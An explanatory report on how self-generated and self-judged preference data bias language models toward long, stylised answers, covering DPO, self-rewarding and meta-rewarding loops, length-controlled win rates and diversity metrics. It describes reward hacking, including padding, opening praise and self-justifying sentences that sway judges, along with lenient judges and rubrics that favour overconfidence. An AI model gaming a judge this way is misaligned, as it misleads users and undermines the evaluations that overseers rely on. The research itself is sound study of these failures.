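# Length and style biases in preference data that language models generate and judge themselves

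## How a model makes its own preference data, and how bias and diversity are measured

To become a chat assistant, a language model first learns to predict text, then learns from example answers to instructions, and then usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this last stage as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. The stage considerably affects the tone, formatting and length of the finished assistant's answers.

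People made the first comparisons by hand. Language models now make many of them because using models costs far less. In most of the popular datasets, a strong model rates answers that other models wrote, but a model can also write and rate the answers itself. These ratings can reflect something other than quality. If the higher-rated answers in a dataset tend to be longer, contain more bold type, or open by praising the question, training pushes the next model towards those features, whether or not they helped a reader. This training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives.

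### Pairs, judges, reward models and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and one marked rejected. The mark may come from a person or from a judge, a language model that developers prompt to score or compare answers. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) formally defines judges that compare answers. Such a judge receives a prompt and two answers, writes tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and ends with a verdict from a fixed list, such as A or B, sometimes with the option of a tie. Other judges score one answer at a time.

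A reward model outputs a number rather than text. Developers train it on preference pairs so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones, usually under the Bradley-Terry assumption, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the difference of 1 into a 73% chance that the first answer is preferred. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Shen, Zheng and colleagues found in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) that reward models trained on human labels can also favour long answers, so the problem does not depend on machine judging.

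The older recipe trains a reward model first and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. It gives each answer y a score s(y) and minimises a loss built from the scores of the two answers:

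$$s(y) = \beta\,\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr), \qquad \text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one (for "win" and "lose"). π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. Their ratio shows how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that answer. The score s(y) is β times the logarithm of this ratio, and is called the answer's implicit reward. β sets how closely training keeps the model to the reference, σ is again the logistic function, and E is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

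At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for a pair is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. With β at 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.47. The next update gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly.

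The formula does not record why one answer won. If length is the most regular difference between chosen and rejected answers, the model can lower the loss by making long answers more probable. The formula also constrains only the gap between the two answers. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, though the rejected answer's falls further, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to text that appears in neither answer. Rafailov and colleagues write that one purpose of tying the model to the reference model in preference training is to preserve varied output, since without this constraint the model may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

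### One prompt through the loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the basic loop with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Given a prompt such as "How can I improve my sleep quality?", the model writes four answers, choosing words with some randomness so that the answers differ. The same model then receives a judging instruction and scores each answer out of five. Because these scores vary between attempts, the model scores each answer three times and the program averages the results.

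Suppose the average scores are 4.3, 4.0, 3.3 and 2.7. The first answer becomes the chosen one, the last becomes the rejected one, and the middle two are discarded. If the highest and lowest scores had been equal, the prompt would have produced no pair. DPO then trains the model on this pair along with thousands of others (3,964 in the first round, 6,942 in the second), and the resulting model writes and scores a new set of answers to begin the next round.

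Suppose the answer that scored 4.3 has headings, numbered steps and 250 words, and the answer that scored 2.7 gives three sound tips in one sentence. Training on this pair may teach the model to give more useful advice, or it may just as easily teach it to use headings or write longer answers. Over thousands of prompts, training strengthens whatever differs most consistently between the preferred and rejected answers, and the next round of sampling starts from a model that already has that tendency.

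Bias can enter this loop through the models that write the answers. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any feature that distinguishes the two models' writing matches the labels perfectly. Answers sampled from the model in training (on-policy data) avoid this problem because the same model writes both answers in each pair. Off-policy data, which comes from other models or earlier versions of the model, may or may not avoid it.

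Bias can also get in through the scorer. Yuan and colleagues had the model judge its own answers, so the blind spots of the writer and the judge are likely to overlap. Others drop the judging prompt. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, scores an answer by the log-probability that the model itself assigns to it. Still others use an outside scorer, which has its own biases. Lambert points out that GPT-4 has a known length bias and a preference for outputs that resemble its own, so a chosen answer is slightly more likely to come from an OpenAI model or one with a similar style.

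The rule that turns scores into pairs can multiply a small bias. Suppose that the answers to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 words, that the judge's scores correlate only weakly with length (0.3), and that both follow bell curves. If two answers are drawn at random and the higher-scoring one is marked as chosen, it will be about 34 words longer than the other on average. With the same judge, the average difference grows to about 62 words if the pair is the best and worst of four answers, and to about 85 if it is the best and worst of eight. The selection rule can also limit length bias. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a version of the loop with eight answers per prompt that admits a pair only if the two answers differ by at most 100 characters and two passes of the judge agree on the winner.

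### When a preference for length or style is a bias

Longer answers often deserve to be preferred. Someone who asks how to sleep better may want ten suggestions rather than three, and numbered steps may make them easier to follow. Lambert observes from votes on Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, that average users often like longer, complete answers. His example of worthwhile length is Starling Beta, a model from March 2024. Preference training made its answers longer and moved it up ten places on Arena. Over the same period, many other models made large gains on automatic chat leaderboards, where a language model judges the answers, without proportionate gains on Arena.

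A preference for a surface feature, such as length, bold type, lists, opening praise or a favourite word, is a bias when the feature raises an answer's score beyond what its usefulness to the reader justifies. One can test for this by changing the feature and keeping the content the same, but the test is hard to apply to a single pair. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that for many queries the expected length is ill-defined, and without a right length there is no fact about how much too long an answer is. Most claims of bias are therefore that, on average across many prompts, scores follow length more closely than the value of the answers can explain.

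In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality of an answer, as a given judge sees it, into desirability and "information mass". Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer to the instruction. It covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy. They assume that quality is proportional to the sum of desirability and information mass.

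Hu and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. GPT-4 answered each instruction normally and then again under a series of altered prompts. It also judged the altered answers against the normal ones, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. In the first half of the experiment, they kept information mass roughly constant and changed desirability. Prompts for biased, illogical, inconsistent or toxic answers produced win rates well below 50%, as did a prompt for verbose answers full of trivia and unrelated detail. Prompts for relevant or logical answers produced win rates above 50%. In the most telling condition, the same answer pasted three times in a row, which triples the length and adds no information, lost to the single copy. In the second half, they put no constraint on desirability and asked for more or less detail. Detailed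 answers beat normal ones, and normal ones beat concise ones.

On this account, a strong judge rewards length mainly because long answers usually carry more content. The account has weaknesses. It assumes by definition that desirability is independent of length, and a prompt that asks for "all relevant aspects" may change how well an answer covers the question as well as how much it contains. GPT-4 also generated both sets of answers and judged them in the main runs. The pasting result does not depend on any of the definitions, but it differed with a weaker judge. The tripled answers won far more often when Llama3-8B was the judge, while the larger Llama3-70B gave results in line with GPT-4's. This matters for self-judging, where the judge can be no stronger than the model in training.

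### Measuring length

The length gap of a dataset is the length of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, averaged over all pairs. If three pairs have chosen answers of 220, 90 and 300 words and rejected answers of 150, 130 and 180, the differences are +70, −40 and +120, and the length gap is 50 words. A few very long answers can produce a gap like this on their own, so it helps to know the feature accuracy of length as well, which is how often the longer answer is chosen (here, in two pairs of three). Hu and colleagues looked at 14 commonly used preference datasets and found that chosen answers were generally longer, but a positive gap does not prove bias, for the reasons above.

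Win rates measure the trained model, unlike the length gap, which measures the preference data. For each prompt, a judge compares the trained model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that the trained model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts give a raw win rate of 60%.

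Raw win rates respond strongly to length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, took the model that served as AlpacaEval's baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and asked it either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. Against its own ordinary answers its raw win rate was 22.9% in the first case and 64.3% in the second. To correct for this they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

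$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\text{model} \;+\; \varphi\cdot\tanh\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right) \;+\; \text{instruction}\right)$$

The first term measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, the middle term measures the effect of length, and the last measures how hard the instruction is. In the middle term, the coefficient φ measures how much extra length helps this model with this judge. The tanh function flattens out, so going from 200 to 400 words matters more than going from 1,200 to 1,400. The length-controlled win rate is what the fitted formula predicts when the middle term is set to zero, as though both answers had the same length. If the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.6 and the instruction term is zero, then length raises the win rate from σ(−0.4), or 40%, which is the length-controlled rate, to σ(0.2), or 55%,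 which is the raw rate.

With the correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between the model ranking and Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models in common, the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Someone can game the corrected score by cutting most answers down to a few characters. The correction includes a safeguard that reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that the length-controlled win rate of a single model still moved between 23% and 29% when only the length instructions changed.

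Hu and colleagues go further and argue that the correction departs from human judgement. They had 25 people who work with language models compare GPT-4's normal answers with answers it wrote under other prompts. One of these, the enhanced prompt, asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical.

| Prompt to GPT-4 | Human raters | GPT-4 judge, raw | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
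| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw column is clearly closer to the human one. The length-controlled column differs from the human column partly because they measure different things. The human raters chose between answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if the lengths had been equal. The human column also suggests that length preference is not just a fault of machines, since the gap between detailed and concise answers was 51 points for people and 50 for the judge.

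Hu and colleagues correct for length by comparing each answer with a baseline answer from the same band of lengths. The human win rate of the concise answers then rises to 29.6% and that of the detailed ones falls to 56.0%, and the judge's win rates are within about a point of the human ones in both cases. The same method gives a rough idea of how much of a typical DPO gain comes from length. For TÜLU 2 70B, an open model, DPO made answers 45% longer and raised the win rate on the ordinary benchmark by 8.3 points. With baseline answers of similar length, the gain was still 7.0 points.

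### Measuring diversity

Response diversity is how much the answers to the same prompt differ. Common metrics measure different aspects of it, and no single number captures them all.

The simplest measure of diversity takes every run of, say, two neighbouring words in a set of answers and divides the number of different runs by the total. "A cat is quiet" and "a cat is clean" contain six two-word runs between them, of which four are different, so the score is 0.67. If the second answer were "try keeping two goldfish", all six would be different and the score would be 1. The measure compares only wording, so "a cat is quiet" and "cats make little noise" would also score 1, although they give the same advice.

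Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the diversity of a set is the average distance over all pairs. Suppose three answers to a question have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and the average is 0.53. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and the result depends on the embedding model, including how much its embeddings reflect tone as well as content.

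Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. If ten answers each recommend a pet, and p is the share that recommend a particular pet, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the pets recommended. It is 0 bits if all ten recommend a cat, 0.92 if eight recommend a cat, one a hamster and one a goldfish, and 1 if five recommend a cat and five a goldfish. Researchers can apply the same formula to the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token, where low entropy means that the model is nearly certain how to go on. Hu and colleagues' information mass is also an entropy, but they compute it for a single answer, so it doesn't measure whether a second answer would be different.

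Length affects several of these measures, because a longer text has more room for new words and also repeats common phrases more often. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions twice, first in at most 200 words and then in 800 to 1,000. With the longer answers, the vocabulary of the whole set nearly tripled, and the frequency of word sequences shared between answers rose almost sevenfold. Those figures cover a whole benchmark rather than repeated answers to one prompt, but length can affect both. If preference training makes answers longer, the added length may partly explain a change in a diversity measure based on word counts.

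Generator diversity is the number of different models that wrote the answers in a dataset, and it can vary independently of response diversity. For example, four models may all recommend a cat in nearly the same words, while a single model that samples with enough randomness may suggest four different animals. Discussions of model collapse, the gradual narrowing that can follow when models train repeatedly on their own output, involve both kinds of diversity. Lambert associates such failures mostly with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model, and lists a mix of source models among the remedies, along with human data, deduplication and strict quality filters. Determining whether a wider pool of generators makes a trained model's answers to the same prompt more varied requires measuring those answers.

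## A model grades its own answers with a written rubric

A language model that has only been pretrained can't reliably follow instructions or score answers out of five, so the self-rewarding loop needs some human data to start. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, used data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. In work published in January 2024, they fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 top-ranked English answers, which taught it to follow instructions, and on 1,630 examples of scoring answers.

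Open Assistant records how people ranked several answers to one prompt, but it has no scores out of five and no written reasons. Yuan and colleagues used an early version of the model, trained only on the 3,200 answers, to write both for the marking examples. They kept its scores only where they put the answers in the same order as people had. They also discarded some examples with a score of 4, because the early model gave that score most often.

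### What the rubric rewards

The judging instruction awards up to five points. An answer earns the first for relevance, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns the fourth if it is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", addresses the question directly and comprehensively, and is well organized. The fifth requires an answer tailored to the question, with expert knowledge and nothing extraneous. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total.

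The rubric doesn't list length as a merit, but two of its points depend on coverage, and a longer answer has more chances to cover things. Padding risks only the last point, since the fourth explicitly allows some lack of concision or focus. In the earlier example about sleep, an answer that gives three sound tips in one sentence might score only 3 because it isn't comprehensive, while a 250-word answer with the same tips and some filler could score 4.

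The fourth point also rewards a style, because an answer must sound like an AI assistant to earn it, which the third point doesn't require. If a model trained on these scores comes to sound more like a standard assistant, this requirement is enough to explain the change, even if the judge has no hidden bias.

The format of the rubric made a large difference too. Yuan and colleagues also tried a five-point rubric that described the scores as a multiple-choice list of quality levels. The early version of the model agreed with human rankings on only 26.6% of pairs when it used this rubric, compared with 65.1% when it used the additive one. Training on the marking examples raised the 65.1% figure to 78.7%.

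### Two rounds of training on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO, though they count three iterations because they include the fine-tuned model before any preference training. In each round, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. Every 200 steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the latest answers with those from the previous checkpoint, and Yuan and colleagues used its verdicts to decide when to stop training. Claude 2 scored none of the training pairs, but any preference it had for long answers could have affected which checkpoint they kept.

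| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled while the answers became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues say that length may have contributed to the result, and they leave both length and reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answer) as open questions. The win rates are not adjusted for length because the length-controlled win rate did not exist yet. Dubois and colleagues' test with concise and detailed versions of one model suggests that length could account for a good part of the gain.

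There is some evidence of a real improvement. Three members of Yuan and colleagues' team compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and the advantage over the fine-tuned baseline grew with each iteration. But the sample was small, the answers differed in length, and Hu and colleagues' raters also preferred longer answers.

Longer answers are unlikely to help on tests with short, fixed answers, and the model did not improve on these. From the first iteration to the third, its score fell from 35.5 to 31.9 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and from 60.3 to 57.7 on grade-school mathematics. On MMLU, a broad exam across many subjects, it stayed at about 69. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose in most categories of instruction but not in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model use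 knowledge it already has. That seems right, and it is consistent with the model having learned either to organise its answers better or simply to write more.

In the last row of the table, the judge seems to improve alongside the writer. That row measures agreement on answers that people wrote, which probably differ from one another more than four samples from a single model do. A judge could get better at judging human-written answers and still be easily swayed by length when judging samples from one model.

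### The shortest good answer against the longest bad one

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024), a preprint that Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) later published in peer-reviewed form, repeated the loop with a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to stop its answers from getting longer. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times with the same additive rubric. The program removed identical answers, usually no more than 50 of the 35,000 in a round, so the seven answers to a prompt nearly always differed in wording, though perhaps not in substance.

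Yuan and colleagues had always paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Wu and colleagues treat answers with nearly the same score as equally good and let length decide between them. A parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how near is near enough. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, the two bands are

$$\text{top: } \bigl[(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\bigr], \qquad \text{bottom: } \bigl[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}\bigr]$$

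The shortest answer in the top band becomes the chosen answer, and the longest answer in the bottom band becomes the rejected one. When ρ is 0, each band contains only a single score, so the rule is the same as the old one. The seven invented answers below show how the rule works.

| Answer | Average score | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.60 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.55 | 2,100 |
| C | 4.40 | 1,700 |
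| D | 4.10 | 1,900 |
| E | 3.85 | 1,500 |
| F | 3.80 | 2,000 |
| G | 3.60 | 1,200 |

With ρ at 0, the pair is A against G, and the chosen answer is 1,400 characters longer. With ρ at 0.1, the top band begins at 4.5, so B replaces A and the length difference falls to 900 characters. With ρ at 0.3, the top band begins at 4.3 and the bottom band ends at 3.9. The pair is now C against F, and the chosen answer is 300 characters shorter than the rejected one. However, the contrast in quality is weaker, since the two scores now differ by 0.6 instead of 1.0.

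*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested the rule by running the fourth round with different settings on a model that had been through three rounds of self-rewarding with length control. The last row of the table shows the result when a plain filter on answers above 2,500 characters replaces the rule.

| Fourth round | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the round | 1,967 | 34.59% | 34.87% |
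| ρ = 0 | 2,063 | 36.11% | 34.68% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.37% | 35.49% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 31.95% | 35.83% |
| Filter above 2,500 | 1,982 | 33.33% | 32.90% |

Without length control, the fourth round raised the raw win rate by 1.5 points and slightly lowered the length-controlled one, so by this measure the whole apparent gain came from longer answers. With ρ at 0.3, the length-controlled rate was about a point higher than with ρ at 0, but the raw rate was more than four points lower. A one-point difference on 805 prompts could easily be chance. The drop in the raw rate is less likely to be, and it may mean that people would like the answers less, because Hu and colleagues found that raw win rates were closer to human choices than length-controlled ones. The ablation is stronger evidence that ρ controls length than that shorter answers are better.

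It also covers only a single round, so we can't tell from it how long the answers would have become after four rounds without length control. In the main experiment, which also trained the judge, a fourth round with ρ at 0 raised the average length from 2,064 to 2,212 characters. It took a ρ of 0.4 to bring the average down to 2,003, a length that plain self-rewarding reached with a ρ of only 0.1. A setting that works for one model and judge may therefore be too weak for another.

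### What a larger pool does to a small bias

A larger pool of answers gives the rule more length bias to correct, as the earlier example with two, four and eight answers showed. A similar piece of illustrative arithmetic can follow quality as well. Let each answer have a quality q and a length ℓ, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and let the two be independent and follow bell curves. The judge's score is

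$$s = q + 0.3\,\ell$$

so length has a modest effect on the score and no connection at all with quality. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.3²), or 1.044. If an answer scores one standard deviation above average, its expected length is 0.3/1.044, or 0.287, standard deviations above average.

The best and worst of seven draws from a bell curve lie 2.70 standard deviations apart on average, while two draws differ by 1.13. Multiplying each distance by 0.287 gives the expected difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers.

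| Answers in the pool | Expected length gap | Expected quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.97 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 2.59 |

The judge's bias is the same in every row. A larger pool increases length and quality in the same proportion, so it is still attractive. But DPO strengthens whatever differs most consistently between the preferred and rejected answers, and that may well be length, since better quality takes a different form for every prompt.

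Averaging many judgements does not reduce the judge's bias toward length. Suppose each judgement also contains random error with a standard deviation of 1. With one judgement per answer, the answers rated best and worst of seven differ by 1.87 in quality and 0.56 in length. With 11 judgements per answer, they differ by 2.49 in quality and 0.75 in length. Averaging removes much of the random error, so the selection depends more on the judge's consistent preferences, including its preference for longer answers.

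### Scores climb towards five

Wu and colleagues introduced their main idea, the meta-judge, because the original loop never trained the judge directly. The meta-judge is the same model with a third prompt. It reads an answer and two of the model's judgements of it, then picks the judgement that follows the rubric more accurately. For each prompt, the program selects the answer whose 11 scores vary the most, because the judge is least certain about that answer. The meta-judge then compares that answer's judgements two at a time, in both orders. The judgement with the best record becomes the chosen one, and the judgement with the worst record becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs alongside the pairs of answers.

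By the usual measures, this worked. On AlpacaEval the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 39.4% after four rounds, while the average answer grew only from 1,899 characters to 2,003. Self-rewarding with the same kind of length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5% at almost exactly the same length. (A trial with an outside reward model in place of the judge did worse in the first round.)

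The meta-judge, too, preferred longer judgements, so Wu and colleagues had to discard pairs in which the chosen judgement was too long. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that when two judgements gave the same answer different scores, the meta-judge picked the one with the higher score 63.04% of the time in the first iteration and 97.68% of the time in the second. By the second iteration, its choice hardly depended on the reasoning in the judgement. The share of comparisons in which it preferred whichever judgement came first also rose, from 44% to 68%.

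A judge trained on such verdicts learns to give high scores. Over two rounds of training, the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 on a scale that ends at 5. All the answers in this test came from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the scores rose because the judge had become more lenient. It also began to give fractional scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instruction asked for whole points. These fractions preserved some of its ability to separate good answers from slightly better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used only pairs of answers in the last two. They list the meta-judge's position bias and the saturated scores among the obstacles to further progress.

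Saturation can also make the length rule choose between answers by length alone, regardless of quality. If all seven answers to a prompt averaged exactly 5, both bands would contain all of them. Unless the program dropped such prompts, the rule would mark the shortest answer as chosen and the longest as rejected.

Even the trained judge was weak. On 170 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders, the judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time after the last round, compared with 56.0% for the original model and 50% for chance. When the judge picked the best and worst of its own seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the choice 64.5% of the time, about the same as the 64.4% for the version without a meta-judge. It's surprising that such a weak judge could produce such gains. Perhaps random errors cancel out over thousands of pairs while a slight preference for better answers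 accumulates. If so, a slight preference for longer answers accumulates in the same way, and GPT-4's verdicts would not reveal it because GPT-4 also favors long answers.

### Length control on a 2025 model

By late 2025 the starting models were much stronger, and many already wrote long answers. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, started from Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model whose AlpacaEval answers averaged 3,100 characters before any self-judging, nearly three times as long as those of the first self-rewarding model. To compare their own method with older ones, they also ran self-rewarding and meta-rewarding on Qwen3-8B, without the initial fine-tuning on human data. Self-rewarding lowered the length-controlled win rate slightly, from 52.4% to between 50% and 51%, and meta-rewarding moved it to between 52% and 55%. Neither made the AlpacaEval answers noticeably longer. The growth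 that Yuan and colleagues saw may therefore have depended partly on a starting model that wrote short answers.

The results differ on two more specific tasks, summarising a news article and continuing a story in about 200 words. The table gives average lengths in characters, with each older method at its best iteration. Online DPO is a variant in which the model writes two answers, picks the better one itself and immediately trains on the pair.

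| | Summaries | Stories | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1,066 | 1,369 | 3,100 |
| Self-rewarding | 922 | 1,887 | 3,074 |
| Meta-rewarding | 1,441 | 2,189 | 3,081 |
| Online DPO | 1,797 | 1,767 | 3,429 |
| SERL | 1,190 | 1,654 | 3,017 |

Every method made the stories longer, even though the instruction set a length. Meta-rewarding made them 60% longer. Online DPO made summaries 69% longer, although summaries are meant to be short. But self-rewarding made summaries shorter, so self-judging does not always lengthen answers.

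SERL replaces scores with comparisons. The model writes four answers to a prompt and judges all six pairs four times each, with the order swapped in half of the judgements. Without the swaps, the judge began to prefer whichever answer came second. An answer's reward is its share of wins, and the judge also earns a reward whenever a verdict agrees with the overall ranking. This trains the judge to be consistent but not necessarily right, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Reinforcement learning then uses the rewards directly, without DPO pairs.

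To control length, Ou and colleagues count a comparison only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and they score each win as the loser's length divided by the winner's. Against an answer of 1,000 tokens, a winner of 900 tokens scores 1.11, a winner of 1,150 scores 0.87, and a winner of 1,300 scores nothing. Under their formula as written, an answer much longer or shorter than the other three also scores nothing, however good it is, because none of its comparisons count. The rule may therefore push all the answers to a prompt towards a similar length.

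Without this control, the average length in summary training passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, while with it the average stayed near 600. (These counts are too high for summaries of about 1,200 characters, so they may include the model's reasoning.) Training cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so the uncontrolled model had nearly reached the limit. The judge's prompt for this task listed conciseness as a criterion and included an instruction not to let length influence the comparison. This growth suggests that such an instruction alone does little to control length.

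On AlpacaEval, SERL raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% and the raw win rate from 55.1% to 69.9%. The gap between the two rates grew from 2.7 points to 10, so by AlpacaEval's regression, length helped the trained model more than the untrained model, even though the trained model's answers were slightly shorter on average. On summaries and stories, the trained model won 62.8% and 61.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, but its answers were 12% and 21% longer, and these win rates are not corrected for length.

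### Kimi K2's rules against praise and self-justification

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had already used self-judging in mid-2025 to train Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters. For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, the reward came mostly from automatic checks. For creative writing and open questions, K2 wrote several answers, then acted as critic and ranked them by comparing pairs against written rubrics. Moonshot trained the critic on public and in-house preference data, and kept updating it during K2's training on answers to the checkable prompts, so that verifiable results would also improve its verdicts on open questions.

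Under K2's first core rubric, an answer should be succinct and fully address what the user wants, in brief paragraphs or compact lists, with no unnecessary detail and no long itemisation unless the task requires it. Concision counts from the start, whereas under Yuan and colleagues' rubric an answer could earn four points before padding affected its score. The second rubric concerns natural conversation, and the third penalises flattery and comments about the question itself. Outside the critic, Moonshot also sets a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, and it cuts off and penalises answers that exceed it.

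Two further rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not begin with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!", and it must not explain why it is good or how it has met the request. The second rule guards against sentences like "this covers every aspect of your problem", which give the user no information but may sway any judge of written text whose rubric includes coverage. Rules like these work only for features that developers have already noticed and can describe. K2 can also weigh the rubrics against its own prior tendencies, although Moonshot can make some of them mandatory.

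Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. It gives two reasons. The rules against self-assessment also cover disclaimers and hedges such as "this may not be accurate", so the critic often penalises an answer for admitting doubt. The rubrics also reward a single, decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation, which can discourage answers that present several views. If two answers recommend the same treatment for back pain and only one adds that the evidence is weak, the critic may rank the more honest answer lower. K2 may therefore sometimes express too much certainty, and Moonshot suggests that future versions of the rubrics could handle uncertainty more carefully.

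## A model scores its own answers by their probability

A model trained with DPO can score its answers without a rubric, because the implicit reward is computed from only the model's own probabilities and those of its reference model. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this score instead of a judge. Their method, DICE (presented at ICLR 2025), improved the models they tried, but the score heavily favoured long answers. In the first round, before any correction, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

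### Where the implicit reward comes from

Preference training with a reward r looks for a model π that earns high rewards without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The best model π* for a given reward multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

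$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

$$\beta\,\bigl[\log\pi^{*}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

The left-hand side is the implicit reward. It differs from the true reward only by β log Z(x), which is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels when one answer is compared with another.

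Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The best model gives them probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of the best model's probabilities to the reference model's are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the true reward, so they preserve the order of the rewards and the differences between them. DPO training never reaches this optimum exactly, and it uses only two answers to each prompt, so a trained model's implicit reward is an approximation.

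### Sixteen answers per prompt

Chen and colleagues started from two open models, Zephyr-7B-beta and a version of Llama-3-8B. Both had already had one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 pairs. For each prompt, the current model wrote 16 answers. Each answer's score was its log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the model's predecessor, multiplied by β. As in the original loop, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. After a round of DPO on 9,600 pairs, the model wrote and scored a new set of answers.

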